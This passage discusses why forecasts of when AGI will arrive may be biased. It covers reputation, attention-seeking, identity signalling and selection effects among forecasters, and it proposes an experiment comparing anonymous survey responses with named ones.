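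Researchers who worry about their reputations might give a later date for AGI than they believe. Someone who predicts 2030 could look foolish within a few years, while someone who predicts 2100 will never have to face the result. But early dates attract attention and funding, which might explain why AI Impacts found that public predictions tend to be earlier than survey answers, though people who expect AGI soon may just be more eager to write about it.

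Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that among people worried about AI safety, giving a high probability of catastrophe has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They offer no data for this, and they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their claim is about catastrophe, but a short timeline for AGI could serve the same purpose, as could a dismissive one among sceptics.

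Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. This could make a group's average unrepresentative even if every member is sincere. Paying people to be honest would not correct this bias, because they would still report what they believe.

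An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A survey team could let a random half of its respondents answer anonymously and tell the rest that it will publish their names with their forecasts. If the named respondents gave later dates than the anonymous ones, they would probably be protecting their reputations, and if they gave earlier dates, they would probably be seeking attention. The experiment wouldn't work for the heads of the leading AI companies, because there are too few of them for anonymity to be believable.
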